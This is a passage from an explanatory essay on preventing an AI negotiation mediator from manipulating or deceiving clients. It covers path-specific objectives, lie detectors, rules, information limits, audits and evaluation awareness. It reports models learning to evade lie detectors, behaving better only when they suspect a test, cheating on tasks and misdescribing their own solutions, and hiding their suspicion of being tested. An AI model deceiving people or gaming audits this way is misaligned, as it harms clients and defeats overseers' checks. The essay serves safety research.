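Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a more thorough approach, in which a system gets no reward for results it achieves by changing certain things, such as people's preferences. They call these things *delicate* because it is hard to say how they should change and easy to do harm by changing them on purpose.

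In Farquhar and colleagues' simplest example, an agent is hurrying to reach an ice cream before it melts, and someone is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues instead score every action as if the person were still standing there. The agent then gains nothing by pushing, so it goes the long way round. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it can respond to the change even though it gets no reward for causing it.

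The equivalent for a mediator is to choose the action a that maximises

E[u(a, w₀)] instead of E[u(a, w(a))],

where w(a) is what the parties want after the mediator has acted, and w₀ is what they would have wanted if it had done something neutral, such as only listening. Suppose dwelling on how miserable a long dispute would be makes Ruth desperate to leave, and raises the chance of a sale from 80% to 95%. The trainer scores that tactic by asking whether Ruth would have accepted in her original frame of mind. The answer is still 80%, so the tactic earns nothing extra.

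The trainer can't observe how Ruth would have behaved if the mediator had never upset her, so this approach requires simulated parties or a good model of real ones. Removing the incentive also doesn't remove side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated system that recommends articles. Readers' tastes drifted more slowly, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. But tastes still drifted, because readers grew fonder of whatever they saw, even when the recommendations were random. Similarly, a mediator that often asks about the house payment for good reasons may still make Ruth anxious about it.

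Treating people's preferences as delicate could severely impair mediation, because good mediators change what people want by calming them down and helping them discover what matters to them. If the trainer also treats beliefs as delicate, the mediator gets no reward for correcting Omar's mistaken fear of a rival shop.

Sahbane and colleagues show an extreme case of this in a small game. One player sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a signal, and the other bets on the number. The first player usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it can gain more from a wrong bet. When the researchers gave the first player no credit for influencing the second, it learned nothing, because it could gain only through that influence.

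They had more success with *shielding*. The trainer starts with a strategy known to be safe and accepts a better one only after checking that it deceives nobody in any possible situation. With this method, the player learned the best honest strategy. But the game has only six possible situations, and nobody could list every situation that might come up between Ruth and Omar.

Another compromise is to let people choose how the mediator may influence them. Carroll and colleagues note that someone can meaningfully consent to influence, for example by asking a recommendation system to get them to learn more mathematics. Ruth could ask the mediator at the start to challenge her price and help her stay calm, but not to remind her of deadlines. It would then get credit for calming her but not for making her anxious. This works only if she chooses before the mediator can influence her.

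### Lie detectors, written rules and limits on information

A *lie detector* for a language model is a program that reads the model's internal activity and estimates whether its answer is deceptive. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested the effects of using one during training. They assumed that human raters prefer a lie they don't notice to the truth, so an undetected lie earned 2 points and a truthful answer 1. A detected lie earned −1. If the detector catches a share p of lies, the average lie earns 2(1 − p) − p points, which is less than a truthful answer earns when p is more than a third.

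However, the average can mislead, because a model that learns which lies go undetected can tell only those. Cundy and Gleave found that some models became honest and others learned to evade the detector. Models were more likely to become honest when the detector was accurate, when they stayed close to their honest starting point, and when they experimented less during training.

An answer counted as deceptive only if earlier information in the conversation directly contradicted it, so the detectors didn't learn to look for paltering (misleading someone with true statements). Extending a detector to cover concealment would be risky for a mediator. If the detector couldn't distinguish keeping Omar's limit secret from lying about it, it would penalise both, and the mediator might learn to reveal the limit.

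Written rules take less work. Developers can put them in the mediator's instructions or train it to follow them, and clients can read them. A rule might forbid the mediator from describing one side's limit to the other, and require it to refuse in the same words whatever the limit is. Otherwise, a mediator that refused only when Omar had plenty of money would reveal that he did. But rules can be too broad. One that forbids all mention of deadlines would stop the mediator from reminding Ruth of hers, and also from warning her that Omar's loan offer really does expire on Friday. The truth constraint on GPT-4o showed that a rule can help a lot, but El and Zou's results suggest that training with a reward can weaken a rule's effect.

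Developers can also limit what the mediator sees and remembers. The mediator can't exploit a house payment it doesn't know about. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid raters who judge its answers, so it can't adapt to each rater's weaknesses as it can with users. If the mediator forgets Ruth after each dispute, it can't learn over several disputes what frightens her.

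But a mediator that doesn't know about the house payment has no reason to suggest payment within three weeks, and one that forgets everything can't notice that Omar broke a promise in an earlier deal. A sensible compromise is to let the mediator ask for a fact when it can say which proposal depends on it, and have it delete the fact once the dispute is over.

### Auditing a mediator

None of these methods is reliable alone, so someone independent has to check the results. Tests of how well a mediator brings people together, such as the one by Yun and colleagues, can't serve as that check, because a mediator could lie without lowering its score.

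An audit could consist of five checks, on simulated disputes and on real ones whose parties consent:

1. Compare the private messages to each side. A mediator may stress different points to Ruth and Omar, but it shouldn't tell each of them that the other is the one refusing to compromise.
2. Check every factual claim against what the mediator knew when it made it. The auditor has to see both limits for this.
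3. Look for paltering. Show the mediator's messages to people who don't know the case, ask what they conclude, and compare their answers with the facts. If most readers conclude from a remark about Omar's bank that he is short of money, the remark is misleading even if it is true.
4. Swap the parties. Run the same dispute twice and change only one thing, such as who pays the mediator's fee. If the price averages $222,000 when Omar pays and $238,000 when Ruth does, the mediator is giving whoever pays about $8,000.
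5. Ask the parties again some weeks later. Would they still sign? What did they think the other side's limit was? The auditor can compare Ruth's answer with the truth without telling her what the truth is.

The last check needs a comparison group, because people regret deals for many reasons. If 30% of the AI mediator's clients regret signing and 20% of a human mediator's clients do, only the 10-point difference needs explaining.

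The first four checks mainly test what the mediator does, and the fifth tests what happens to the people. Akbulut and colleagues call the corresponding harms *process harm* and *outcome harm*. They argue that tests without human participants can't measure whether manipulation succeeds, which depends on how a person reacts.

An auditor could also tell people which tactics the mediator is using and measure how much its messages still persuade them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that warns people about manipulative tactics during a conversation with an AI system, and evaluates the warnings by how people's beliefs change. If a mediator's messages persuade people much less when the tactics are labelled, the messages probably depended on people not noticing them.

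Audit samples have to be large or well chosen. If a mediator cheats only the most vulnerable 2% of clients, an audit of 50 randomly chosen clients has a 36% chance of including none of them (0.98⁵⁰). Auditors would need 149 clients to bring this below 5%. Deliberately looking for clients who are in a hurry, have no lawyer or seem to trust the mediator completely takes less work. Standard tests are a poor substitute for these audits. When Williams and colleagues gave their most harmful models public tests for flattery and toxic language, many scored about the same as before training.

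### When the mediator suspects a test

Auditing a mediator on simulated disputes shows how it behaves in real ones only if it behaves the same way in both, but recent models often suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

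A model's suspicion that it is being tested does no harm if the model would act the same without it. Anthropic's published principles for Claude include "Behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed" (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). But when Anthropic analyzed Mythos 5.2's internal activity, it linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The analysis gives little idea of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, and cheema wants Anthropic to measure the effect.

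Other evidence suggests that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness reduced it. In a quick experiment on one task, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line telling Claude Fable 5.2 that the task was part of a benchmark. Its rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

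If a mediator deceives people less often when it suspects a test, an audit can understate how often it deceives them in real disputes. Suppose it deceives someone in 1% of disputes when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of the auditor's disputes, the auditor will see deception in about 1.2% of them. If it suspects a test in only 20% of real disputes, it will deceive someone in 4.2% of them, about three and a half times the rate the auditor saw.

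The auditor can't rely on the mediator to say when it suspects a test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Apparent good behaviour in a test can also mislead the auditor. Fable 5.2 seemed almost never to cheat on most of peralice's tasks, and when the grading software flagged a few attempts, peralice first assumed the software was wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions.

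Auditors can test directly whether a model can tell tests from real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues did this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), alongside tests of whether models would sabotage safety research. Auditors can also make simulated disputes more realistic by adding spelling mistakes, long silences and parties who change their minds, but a more capable model will notice subtler signs that it is being tested.

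Auditing a mediator's real work, which leaves a complete written record, is better than trying to make tests look real. With the parties' consent, an auditor can draw a random sample of finished disputes and apply the same checks. The mediator can't know in advance which disputes the auditor will choose. The operator can truthfully tell it that any dispute might be audited, so that any good behaviour the mediator shows because it suspects a test carries over to real clients. This protects less against a mediator that behaves well in ordinary disputes and waits for one valuable enough to be worth getting caught, as the late betrayers in DeepMind's Diplomacy games did.
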